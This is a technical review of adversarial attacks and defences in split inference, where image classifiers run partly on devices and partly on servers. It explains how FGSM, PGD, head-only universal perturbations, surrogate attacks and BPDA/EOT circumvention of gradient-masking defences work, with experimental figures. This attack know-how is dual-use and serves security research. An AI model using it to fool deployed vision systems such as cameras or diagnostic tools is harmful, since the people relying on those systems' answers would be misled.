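# Adversarial defences in split inference: why pre-processing, gradient masking, adversarial training and dataset encryption fall short when only part of the model is visible

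## Split inference, adversarial examples, and who can see which part of the model

Split inference, also called split computing or collaborative inference, means running one neural network on two machines. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, combines them using parameters fixed in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. In split inference, a phone, camera or drone runs the first few layers and sends the resulting numbers to a server, which runs the rest and produces the answer. Its main use so far is image recognition, where the most accurate networks are too demanding for a small device.

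An attacker can make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing an image so slightly that a person would not notice. Researchers have proposed many defences against these adversarial examples, but they designed and tested most of them on networks that one party holds whole. Split inference breaks that assumption. How well the defences still work depends mostly on which party is missing which part of the model.

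### Head, tail and split point

The layers on the device form the head and the layers on the server form the tail. The split point is the layer where the head ends, and the intermediate features are the numbers that the head outputs and the device sends. Writing x for the input and z for the features, z = head(x) and the answer is

f(x) = tail(z) = tail(head(x)).

*Split Computing and Early Exiting for Deep Learning Applications* (Matsubara, Levorato and Restuccia, 2021) describes the simplest arrangement, in which the head and tail are the first and last layers of an existing network, with the same parameters. The split network computes the same function as the whole one, so any altered image that fools one also fools the other. Splitting a network therefore does not by itself make it more robust.

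Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *DS-Net* that models are usually split because running everything on the device takes too long or drains the battery, while sending everything to the cloud runs into limited bandwidth. The best split point changes with link conditions and the load on the device, so their system can switch between several. Privacy is another reason to split, since the raw image never leaves the device.

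Whether splitting saves time depends on the size of the features, which are often larger than the image early in a network. For example, the first block of layers in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, outputs a 56 × 56 grid with 256 values at each position, according to the layer sizes in *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), an astronomy paper that uses the network. If the network is cut after this block, the device must send 256 × 56 × 56 = 802,816 values per image, or about 3.2 MB at 32 bits (four bytes) each.

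The input has only 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 values, and Matsubara and colleagues put the average size of such an image at 44.77 KB as a JPEG. The features therefore take up roughly 70 times as much space as the JPEG. Sending the features over a 10 Mbps link takes about 2.6 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for the JPEG.

As with ResNet-50, sending early features from VGG-16, an older classifier, can take more bandwidth than sending the raw input. *Study on traffic characteristics and performance requirements for AI/ML model transfer* (2020), a draft from 3GPP, the body that standardises mobile networks, gives figures for video at 30 frames a second. Uncompressed frames take 145 Mbps, while the features after the first pooling layer take 720 Mbps. The features take less bandwidth than the raw frames only after the fourth pooling layer, when the device has already run most of the layers. According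 to the draft, a 5G user can expect an upload rate of up to 73 Mbps.

This explains why Neurosurgeon, the first system to search for the best split point, found that for most of the networks it considered the best choice was the input or the output, meaning no split at all. Engineers have since turned to compression. 3GPP (2025) lists ratios of 2:1 to 4:1 for storing each value in fewer bits, and 5:1 to 10:1 when a further coding step follows. Even at 4:1, the ResNet-50 features take up 0.8 MB, far more than the JPEG. Larger reductions usually require a bottleneck, a narrow layer placed at the split point and trained together with its neighbours. In preliminary tests on the object detector YOLOv5, Zhang and colleagues reduced the features from 5,200 KB to 6 KB. Accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.7% on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and from 35.4% to 27.2% on the drone images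 of VisDrone.

Bottlenecks matter for security in two ways. First, whoever trains one normally has the whole model during training. Second, bottlenecks allow very small heads, so a party who sees only the head may see very little of the model. Matsubara and colleagues mention a head with about 10,000 parameters, whereas even a network designed for phones has several million.

### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

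Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its loss, a number L that measures how wrong the answer f(x) is when the correct label is y. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the input to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the formulation that most later work follows:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

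Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget. A common budget of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. An adversarial example is an input x + δ, with δ within the budget, that the network misclassifies. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class and minimises the loss for that class instead.

To solve this problem attackers use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. It is a list with one number per pixel value, giving how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the cheapest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one step, moving every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

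x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

Their explanation of why such a crude step works starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by ε·m·n. The change to each pixel stays tiny, while the change to the output grows with the number of pixels. For a ResNet-50 input and a budget of 8/255, ε·n is about 4,700. Random noise of the same size has no such effect because its changes to the output mostly cancel, whereas the gradient gives a direction in which they add up.

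Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for FGSM to work on them. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with a large budget of 0.25 (on a scale from 0 to 1) produced an error rate of 99.9% in a simple classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. The attacker moves by a small amount α, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and clips the result whenever it strays outside the budget:

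xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL at xₜ)).

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD gets stuck in poor local maxima by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in different places, but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and PGD became the standard test for defences.

Both methods depend on ∇ₓL, and in a split network this quantity has two factors. By the chain rule of calculus,

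∇ₓL = J(x)ᵀ · ∇_zL,

where ∇_zL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and J(x) is the table of derivatives showing how much each feature moves when each pixel value moves. Computing ∇_zL requires the tail. Computing J(x) requires the head. A party with only one half of the network has only one of the two factors, and much of what follows about attacks and defences comes down to who can obtain the other.

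### What the attacker cannot see, and what the defender cannot see

A model can be partially visible to the attacker or to the defender. Defence is easier when the attacker lacks the tail, but harder when the defender lacks it, because they then have to protect a function they cannot compute. The two cases are often confused in arguments about split inference.

The standard terms for attackers come from research on whole models. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its defences if the attack is adaptive. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls between the two, for example knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

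The partial-access attacker in split inference does not fit these terms well, because they know the exact parameters of some layers and nothing about the parameters of the others. *Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Learning* (Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues, 2024) studies one version of this case. The attacker has broken into the device, has all the head's parameters, and can collect a small set of images, but never sees the tail's output and does not know the full list of classes. This attacker can compute exact gradients through the real first layers, which a black-box attacker cannot do, but lacks the feedback that a black-box attacker gets from the model's answers.

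That describes a surveillance camera reporting to a control room reasonably well. It fits a phone app that shows its user the result less well, because an attacker with the head can also read the model's answers and is strictly stronger.

Several of the best-known defences train on the gradient of the final loss or test against it, so defenders mainly need to know whether they can compute it. The table lists the usual arrangements. Any of these parties could be the attacker, in which case its entries describe what it can use in an attack.

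| Party | What it holds | Gradient of the final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Owner who trained the whole model and ships the head to devices | Head and tail | Yes, at the input and at the features |
| Device owner who has only the head | Head | No, unless the server sends back the gradient at the features |
| User of a sealed device | No parameters; can run the head and read the features | No; with the server's help, at the features only |
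| Server that has only the tail | Tail | At the features, yes; at the input, no |
| Server that has only the middle layers | Middle | No, unless the device sends back the gradient at the middle's output; even then, not at the input |
| Eavesdropper on the link | No parameters; sees the features | No |

The first row probably describes most commercial systems. A company trains a classifier, puts the first layers in its camera and keeps the rest on its own servers. The split affects only how the model is deployed. The company still has a complete copy, which it can attack, test and retrain like any unsplit model.

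The other rows arise when different organisations hold the pieces. Okada and Nishio (2026), in *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing*, describe systems whose users cannot inspect or change the head or the tail, because the vendor ships a proprietary program or builds the layers into a chip. The arrangement with only the middle layers on the server comes from split learning, in which the device and the server also train the network together. Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, call it U-shaped because the data go from the device to the server and back to the device for the last layers. The input and the answer both stay on the device.

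Several of the entries that begin with "no" include an important exception, introduced by "unless". In ordinary split learning, the server computes ∇_zL and sends it to the device, which completes the calculation through the head. Neither party sees the other's parameters. Okada and Nishio use the same exchange to train a small correction module on the device while the head and tail stay frozen. Two cooperating parties can therefore produce the full attack gradient, and in principle train against it, even when neither holds the complete model. The obstacle is the amount of data they must exchange. With the uncompressed ResNet-50 features, every PGD step sends 3.2 MB in each direction, so ten steps on a single image transfer about 64 MB.

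If the server returns ∇_zL for any features and label that a device submits, the exchange also gives an attacker who has extracted the head everything needed for a white-box attack.

### Two places to attack

An attacker can alter the input before the head processes it, or alter the features on their way to the tail. Altering the input may take only a sticker on a road sign or an edited image file, and the pixel budget applies because a person might see the change. Altering the features requires control of the device or the link. No person looks at the features, so any budget there is the experimenter's convention, and the altered features need not correspond to any possible image. Authenticated encryption keeps outsiders from tampering with the link, but it doesn't protect against a compromised device, which can encrypt altered features before sending them.

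*Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (2023) studies the second route and reports that features from deeper layers are more robust than those from earlier ones. This makes design harder, because an early split suits weak devices better.

### Wrong answers and leaked images

Both of these routes lead to wrong answers. Much of the security literature on split inference is instead about the risk that the server or an eavesdropper will work out from the features what the original image looked like. NIST classifies the first problem as an integrity violation and the second as a privacy compromise.

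The two attacks solve different problems. In a reconstruction attack, as Shabbir and colleagues formulate it, the attacker has intercepted the features z and searches for an input x* that minimises

L_rec(head(x*), z) + λR(x*).

The first term measures how far the guess's features are from the intercepted ones. The second, with weight λ, penalises guesses that do not look like natural images. The formula does not include the tail, because the attacker does not care about the network's answer. Recent versions, such as the one in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025), use an image-generating network to produce the guesses.

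A defence can fully prevent reconstruction and still do nothing against adversarial examples. The system in *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (2026) encrypts the features so that the servers never see them unencrypted. Its threat model trusts the user's device and assumes servers that follow the protocol but try to learn what they can. Rossolini and colleagues assume nearly the reverse, with a compromised device and a secure server. If someone feeds the encrypted system an adversarial image, the features will stay private, but the servers will still compute the wrong answer.

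The split learning taxonomy has four classes of attack. Three aim at private information (inputs, labels, or general properties of the data), and the fourth covers tampering with the model, for example by planting backdoors during training. There is no separate class for altering an input after training. When a paper describes a split-inference system as secure, it is worth checking which kind of attack the claim covers.

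### An example with two numbers

A very small network illustrates what a party with only the head can and cannot work out. The input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The head multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 1, so the features are z₁ = 3x₁ and z₂ = x₂. The tail uses only one of the two features and outputs "stop sign" if that feature is above 0.45. For the input (0.2, 0.5), the features are (0.6, 0.5), so the output is "stop sign" whichever feature the tail uses.

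Now suppose an attacker can change the inputs by a total of 0.1 and must choose where to apply it. An attacker who sees only the head will change x₁, because the head triples it. Lowering x₁ from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers z₁ from 0.6 to 0.3. The model then fails to recognise the stop sign if the tail reads z₁, but the attack has no effect on the answer if the tail reads z₂. A white-box attacker would know to lower x₂ in that second case, which takes z₂ from 0.5 to 0.4 and changes the answer.

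The usual budget limits each pixel separately, so in this example the attacker could change both inputs at once and be sure of some effect. But real tails combine many features with positive and negative weights, so the effects of the two changes can cancel. If the tail computes z₁ − 3z₂, raising both inputs by 0.1 adds 0.3 and subtracts 0.3, which leaves the result unchanged, whereas raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by the same amount changes it by 0.6. The attacker can't tell from the head which of these to do.

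A defender who sees only the head also doesn't know whether the tail reads z₁ or z₂, and this is a bigger problem for them than for an attacker. They might train the head to withstand changes to x₁, the input it amplifies. If the tail reads z₂, those changes were already harmless, and the real weakness, x₂, remains. They might instead cut the multiplier from 3 to 1 to reduce the influence of x₁. If the tail reads z₁, it now receives 0.2 instead of 0.6 and misses the stop sign even when there is no attack.

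The attacker can guess, because little is lost if a perturbation fails on one network or image, and the next may work. Guessing is also more likely to work on a real network than in this example, because a real tail draws on thousands of features at once. An attacker who strongly disturbs many features is unlikely to miss everything the tail uses. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Rossolini and colleagues caused high error rates with perturbations computed from the first layers alone.

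## Two attacks that need only part of the model

A standard attack needs both J(x), the effect of each pixel on the features, and ∇_zL, the effect of each feature on the loss. An attacker who has only the head can compute J(x) but not ∇_zL. Two teams therefore designed attacks that don't use the loss. They push the features as far as possible from their normal values and expect the unseen layers to turn these abnormal features into a wrong answer. One team assumed the attacker holds the head, and the other assumed the attacker holds only the middle layers.

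### A perturbation computed from the head alone

Rossolini and colleagues look for a universal perturbation, a single alteration that causes errors on most images it is added to. The attacker can compute it in advance and add it to every frame. The attacker may not need access to the target device, because cameras of the same model usually run the same head. They can take one camera apart, compute a perturbation from the head's parameters, and add it to images meant for the others.

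The version of the attack published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2026 measures how far the features have moved by their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

This is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The attacker solves

minimise the average over images x of cos(head(x), head(x + δ)), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

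At each step they run a batch of images through the head with and without δ, compute the gradient of the similarity with respect to δ, take a small step that lowers the similarity, and clip δ to the budget. They don't need labels or answers from the server. They must start from a small random δ, because at δ = 0 the two sets of features are identical, so the similarity is at its maximum and the gradient is zero. *Data-Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-Box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) had used the same measure against whole networks.

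The experiments cover four image classifiers trained on ImageNet. The researchers divided the backbone of each network, meaning everything before the final classification layers, into four parts of roughly equal depth. They gave the attacker the first part, then the first two, and so on. The table shows accuracy under attack. For comparison, the last two columns show accuracy under a perturbation computed on a different network (the most damaging of three) and under one computed with full access to the network being attacked.

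| Network attacked | First quarter visible | Half | Three quarters | Whole backbone | Best transfer from another network | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.62% | 2.58% | 2.60% | 0.20% | 11.15% | 0.70% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.68% | 2.58% | 1.36% | 0.86% | 8.71% | 0.68% |
| VGG16 | 0.82% | 1.52% | 0.82% | 0.48% | 8.76% | 0.44% |
| Wide ResNet | 20.98% | 10.33% | 4.72% | 2.32% | 20.04% | 1.80% |

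Without an attack, these networks classify more than 70% of ImageNet images correctly. For three of the four, an attacker with the first quarter of the network, measured by depth, did about as well as one with the whole network. In ResNet-50, the first quarter ends after the first block of layers and contains about 225,000 of the network's 25.6 million parameters, or less than 1%.

The transfer column represents a black-box attacker who has a different network trained on the same task. The results depend heavily on which network the attacker has. Against ResNet-50, a perturbation made on MobileNetV2 reduced accuracy to 45.24%, while one made on the wide ResNet, which is closely related to ResNet-50, reduced it to 8.71%. For an attacker targeting the wide ResNet, having the first quarter of that model was no better than having a complete ResNet-50.

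There are two reasons to read the table with some caution. First, it has no stated perturbation budget. The paper's other ImageNet experiments use 10/255 and 16/255, both above the common 8/255, so an attacker limited to 8/255 would probably do less damage. Second, the transfer and white-box columns use a universal attack from 2017, which is presumably why the head-only attack slightly outdid the white-box one on MobileNetV2. A newer transfer attack might narrow the gap. However, the black-box attacker had surrogates trained on the same ImageNet classes, which a real attacker may not be able to get.

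All four networks had only ordinary training; adversarial training makes the attack harder without stopping it.

### Aiming at a chosen class

An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as a surveillance system reporting an intruder as a dog, needs some idea of what features the target class produces. Rossolini and colleagues assume the attacker has 50 images of that class, plus a larger set of other images (1,000 in the experiments) that need no labels beyond "not the target".

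The attacker runs all of these through the head and, at each of several layers l, trains a small classifier g_l to tell the target class from everything else. The classifier averages each type of feature over the whole image, so it learns which features are active and ignores where they are. The attacker then looks for a single δ that makes all these classifiers report the target class:

δₜ₊₁ = clip(δₜ + α · sign(Σ ∇g_l / ‖∇g_l‖)),

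where the sum runs over the layers and a batch of images, and the gradients are with respect to δ. Dividing each gradient by its length keeps any one layer from dominating.

The classifiers in effect replace the missing tail, and how well they do so depends on how much of the network the attacker can see. The next table gives the share of test images that the network classified as "brain coral", the target class.

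| Network attacked | First quarter visible | Half | Three quarters | Whole backbone | Best transfer from another network | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 4.26% | 4.26% | 7.04% | 67.66% | 34.39% | 97.91% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.14% | 10.27% | 38.63% | 90.17% | 59.87% | 94.30% |
| VGG16 | 0.06% | 1.78% | 44.62% | 80.36% | 66.11% | 96.90% |
| Wide ResNet | 0.16% | 7.78% | 40.94% | 74.51% | 36.75% | 89.22% |

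About 0.1% of the test images really are brain coral, so for three of the networks the first quarter gave the attacker essentially no control. With the whole backbone, the success rate came within about 4 percentage points of full access on ResNet-50, but fell about 15 to 30 points short on the other three. The transfer attack did far better at shallow depths. An attacker who has a small head and wants a specific wrong answer would therefore do better with a complete network trained on the same classes, if they can find one. The table covers only one target class, and the researchers found that results vary a good deal with the class. The budget was probably 10/255, because this half of the comparison extends an experiment that used that value.

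A targeted attack can lower a model's accuracy even when it fails to produce the target class. In an earlier version of the paper, a perturbation of 10/255 aimed at "tench", a fish, and computed from the first quarter of the model reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 33% and MobileNetV2's to 12%. Without an attack, the most common answer came up about ten times in 5,000 images. Under attack, a few classes came up much more often, though usually not the target class. An attacker who could see the answers might exploit this by targeting many classes in turn and keeping the perturbation that produces the answer they want. Rossolini and colleagues leave that idea for future work, and the attacker they study, who sees no answers, could not use it.

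Attackers can also get deep access without breaking into a device, because many systems are built on published backbones. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors of AI-generated images that use a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Their attacker knows the transformer, trains a stand-in for the layers after it, and runs PGD. Success rates were often comparable to those of white-box attacks. A company that keeps only the last layers of such a model secret can expect similar results.

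### Why the damage carries through unseen layers

A simplified tail helps explain why causing an error is so much easier than causing a chosen one. Suppose the tail is linear: each class k has a list of weights w_k, its score is w_k · z, and the network answers with the highest-scoring class. If the perturbed features have the same length as the originals, they equal

z′ = c·z + u,

where c is the cosine similarity and u is at right angles to z. The lead of the correct class y over another class k is then

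(w_y − w_k) · z′ = c · (original lead) + (w_y − w_k) · u.

The attacker can shrink the first term without knowing any of the weights. If they lower the similarity to 0.2, every lead falls to a fifth, so a 5-point lead over the closest wrong class becomes a 1-point lead. The second term then shifts each lead up or down by an amount the attacker did not choose. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for every image, and the answer changes if the shift cancels the remaining lead over any one of them.

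A chosen class has to score higher than the correct class and the other 998. For that, u has to point towards the chosen class's weights, which are in the tail. The attacker in the earlier stop-sign example had the same difficulty.

Real tails are nonlinear, especially when they contain three quarters of a deep network, and later layers could in principle filter out the disturbance. They mostly don't, probably because early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, from which the later layers build everything else. Every class depends on these features, so a perturbation that swamps them leaves the tail with little usable information, whatever its parameters. The perturbations that Rossolini and colleagues computed from the first quarter of MobileNetV2 consist mostly of fine, rapidly varying patterns, as one would expect if they act on texture.

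Research on ordinary black-box attacks supports this. *TRM-UAP* (2023) describes a universal attack that targets only low-level, generic features to improve transfer between networks. It achieved the highest average success rate among attacks that use no real images.

Still, the wide ResNet kept 21% accuracy when the attacker saw only its first quarter, compared with 2.3% when the attacker saw the whole backbone. For some networks, the attack evidently does less damage when the attacker sees only part of the model.

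The features that make early layers easy to disrupt also make it hard to use them to target a particular class. In the early layers of ResNet-50, images of different classes overlap heavily. An image that resembles brain coral at that stage probably has similar textures and colours, but so do images of many other things. Rossolini and colleagues followed a perturbed image through the network. The perturbation, computed from the early layers, moved the image towards the target class in those layers, but by three quarters of the way through the network the image was no longer close to the target.

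### A server that holds only the middle layers

*On the Robustness of Split Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines the U-shaped arrangement, where the first and last layers stay on the users' devices. Its attack, SLADV, was an early test of whether a server with only the middle layers could produce adversarial images.

A server has little need for altered images while it is taking part in inference, because it can cause wrong answers by returning wrong features. Fan and colleagues consider a server that hands over its layers after training, so that the users can assemble the complete model and deploy it, perhaps for medical diagnosis. The server's operator might then profit from altered images, for example by making fraudulent insurance claims.

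The server can't compute J(x) for the real first layers, so it trains a surrogate for them while the main model is still in training. In each round it receives the features head(x) of a user's image x. It also has some unlabelled images x′ of its own. It adjusts the surrogate to reduce

L_sim = ‖surrogate(x′) − head(x)‖.

The server also tampers with the users' training. SLADV adds α times the gradient of L_sim to the gradient that the server sends back to each device, which pulls the real first layers towards the surrogate. The users receive only the sum, so they cannot easily tell that anything is wrong. (This α is a weight on the tampering, unrelated to the step size in PGD.)

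To make an adversarial image, the server passes an image through the surrogate and then through its own middle layers. It changes the pixels to lower the cosine similarity between the outputs for the original and altered images. Like the head-only attack, this attack does not use the last layers.

Fan and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 that ten users trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The users held the first two layers and the last, and the server held the other 15. With 128 unlabelled images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, the attack lowered accuracy by 20.31 percentage points. With 4,096 images, accuracy fell by 35.22 points, from about 78% to 43%. The server's images did not have to resemble the users' closely. With 4,096 house-number photographs from SVHN, accuracy fell by 27.84 points, compared with 29.86 for the same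 number of images from CIFAR-10 itself.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 of 255 brightness steps, nearly ten times the common budget of 8/255. Random noise that strong would probably cause many errors by itself, but none of the paper's tables include it for comparison. Rossolini and colleagues included random noise when they tested vision transformers at 16/255.

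The missing comparison matters more because the published procedure can't work exactly as described. It starts from zero perturbation and, in the experiments, takes a single step. Cosine similarity is at its maximum there, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for the step. Perhaps the code started from random values. If it started from zero and used only the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does, rounding errors may have set the direction, and the perturbation would have been close to random noise. Accuracy does drop further when the server has more images, which suggests that the surrogate contributes something. But the tampering also depends on those images, so it could explain the larger drop instead.

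The tampering accounts for more than half of the largest result. When Fan and colleagues set α to 0, so that the server returned unaltered gradients, the drop with 4,096 CIFAR-100 images was 15.15 points instead of 35.22. At α = 100, the drop was 41.58 points. Tampering at the default strength lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by about two points, which users might not notice.

They argue that the tampering helps by making the surrogate more like the real first layers. If their outputs never differ by more than d on the same input, their average slopes over a perturbation of size ‖δ‖ differ by at most 2d/‖δ‖, so a perturbation designed for one should have a similar effect on the other. This is reasonable, but L_sim doesn't measure d. It compares the surrogate's features for one image with the real features for an unrelated image, because the server never sees the users' images. Both sets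 of layers could lower L_sim by making their features vary less from image to image. Some of the extra damage might therefore come from a more fragile model rather than a better surrogate, and the experiments don't separate these two effects.

Two earlier transfer attacks, which trained a complete surrogate on 4,096 labelled CIFAR-10 images, lowered accuracy by 23.71 and 25.43 points, while SLADV lowered it by 29.86. With honest gradients, however, SLADV lowered it by only 12.58 points. Fan and colleagues ran the earlier attacks with the settings recommended in the original papers, and they do not say whether the budget was the same as SLADV's.

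Designers may find it useful that SLADV became less effective as users kept more of the early layers. For CIFAR-100 images, the drop it caused shrank from 35.22 to 27.47 points over the four depths tested, and making the surrogate deeper to match raised it only to 30.30.

The evidence that a server can do serious harm with only the middle layers is much weaker than the evidence that an attacker with the head can. However, SLADV shows that a server taking part in training has opportunities that it lacks once the model is fixed.

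### Surrogates trained on intercepted features

A third kind of attacker has none of the model's parameters but can read the features on their way to the server. *Exploiting edge features for transferable adversarial attacks in distributed machine learning* (Rossolini, Brau and colleagues, 2025) showed that these features help such an attacker build a much better surrogate of the whole network.

The attacker submits images to the system and records the resulting features. These usually travel as one long list, so the attacker first has to recover their original arrangement in rows, columns and channels. Neighbouring positions in an image tend to have related values, so the correlations between list entries form a regular pattern, and its spacing gives the width of the grid. With 512 recorded lists, this method found the correct width in every case tested.

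The attacker then trains a surrogate with its own split. Half of the training loss penalises differences between the surrogate's features and the intercepted ones, and the other half penalises differences between its answers and the target's. If the target's answers are not available, the attacker can use the images' true labels instead. Finally, the attacker runs an ordinary attack on the surrogate and submits the resulting images to the real system.

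In the main experiments, the attacker had 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 and used VGG16 as the surrogate. PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255 transferred to the target 96% of the time, compared with 61% when the surrogate was trained without the features. When the attacker could not see the target's outputs during training, the features still raised the success rate by 27 percentage points.

The researchers also tested GFCS, an attack that uses a surrogate to choose its queries and then refines the perturbation based on the target's outputs. They limited the size of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to 1.0 and allowed up to 100 queries. Against ResNet-56, the success rate rose from 69% to 96%, and the average number of queries in successful attacks fell from 25 to about 11. A surrogate trained on features and true labels, without the target's outputs, reached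 95.7%, while one trained on the target's full output scores, without the features, reached 69.6%. The features were therefore more useful than the target's outputs for building a surrogate, although GFCS still needs those outputs during the attack.

The gains were smaller on SVHN. At a budget of 8/255, the attack success rate against ResNet-50 rose from 62% to between 73% and 79%, depending on the split point. Against MobileNetV2, it rose from 74% to 88% with the deepest split tested but did not improve with the shallowest. At 2/255, no attack on any of the three networks succeeded more than a third of the time, with or without the features.

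Deeper splits generally helped this attacker, because deeper features reveal more about how the network reaches its answer. Deeper splits also help an attacker who has stolen the head, especially one aiming at a chosen class. A larger head made the attack harder only for the server with the middle layers.

The attacker doesn't know where the real network is split, and a bad guess can weaken the attack. When the target was split late and the surrogate early, training on the features made the attack less successful than ignoring them. But the attacker can train several surrogates with different split points on the same recordings and keep the one that classifies ordinary images most accurately. In the experiments, that surrogate's perturbations usually transferred best.

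To train the surrogate, the attacker must know which image produced which features, so someone who sees only the traffic from other people's cameras could not carry out the attack as described. Encrypting the link keeps outsiders from reading the features, unless they can obtain the key or get the features from the device itself. But encryption does not stop a customer of a split-inference service who can read the features on their own device from attacking other customers.

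## Gradient masking, and hiding the tail as a defence

An attacker who holds only part of a split network lacks part of the gradient. Many defences for whole networks also try to deny the attacker a gradient that is useful for finding adversarial examples, even though the attacker has all the parameters. Researchers call this gradient masking.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" and showed a way around such defences. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the target's answers, uses the surrogate's intact gradients to alter images so that they fool it, and then gives those images to the target. This worked against defensive distillation, which trains a network to be insensitive to tiny input changes and had stopped attacks computed on the network itself. It also worked against a network trained to withstand small perturbations,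 which misclassified up to 71.25% of the altered images. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) used surrogates against defences that deliberately obscure their gradients, again without access to the defence's parameters.

Gradient masking fails because the network still makes the same errors. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to move in. But raising a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, and enough such changes will fool the network.

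### Three ways of losing the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can mask gradients.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds it exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The code changes only when the value crosses a threshold, so the gradient is zero between thresholds and undefined at them.

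Gradients can also shatter by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes networks trained on voting data that often gave one of their two classes a probability of exactly 1. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the class scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, so it is exactly zero when such a prediction is right. The researchers traced the problem to the limited precision of computer arithmetic and solved it by attacking with a different loss.

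Some defences make gradients stochastic by randomly transforming the input. One enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330 and places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position, and a perturbation computed for one may not work for another.

The third form, vanishing or exploding gradients, affects defences that feed a network's output back into it many times. PixelDefend uses an image-generating network to replace a suspicious image with a more probable one close to it, in a long series of small decisions. To differentiate through the series, an attacker has to multiply the derivatives of all the steps, and the product can be too small or too large to be much use for choosing which direction to change the image in. If each step contributes a factor of 0.9, the product after 100 steps is about 0.00003, and if each contributes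 1.1, it is about 14,000.

### How seven defences fell

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as able to withstand white-box attackers, and none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation budgets used in the original papers.

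Their first technique, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), deals with steps that have no useful derivative. The attacker runs the real defence forwards to get the network's answer. On the way back, when computing the gradient, they replace the troublesome step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If the defence is a pre-processing step g that changes the image only slightly, so that g(x) ≈ x, the simplest replacement is to pretend that g does nothing:

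∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

In the rounding example, the attacker rounds 0.54 to 0.5, works out which direction raises the loss at 0.5, and moves the original 0.54 in that direction. Each step is slightly wrong, but the attack still succeeds over many steps. For thermometer encoding, the replacement is a set of ramps that rise gradually where the real code jumps from 0 to 1. The attacker should keep the real defence in the forward direction. When the researchers used the approximation in both directions, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

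The second technique, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), deals with randomness. At each step the attacker draws several random transformations t₁, …, t_k and averages the gradients:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)).

Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several random draws, which gives a direction that works for most draws. Ten draws per step were enough against a defence that randomly switches off neurons. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed random resizing, dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". The strongest attack it tested left 32.8% accuracy. EOT reduced this to zero, even when an attack had to fool the network ten times out of ten to count as successful.

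| Defence | What it does | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the image or rebuilds parts of it | BPDA, EOT or both | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs whose distances to their neighbours look abnormal | Adversarial examples with high confidence | 5% |
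| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | EOT | 0% |
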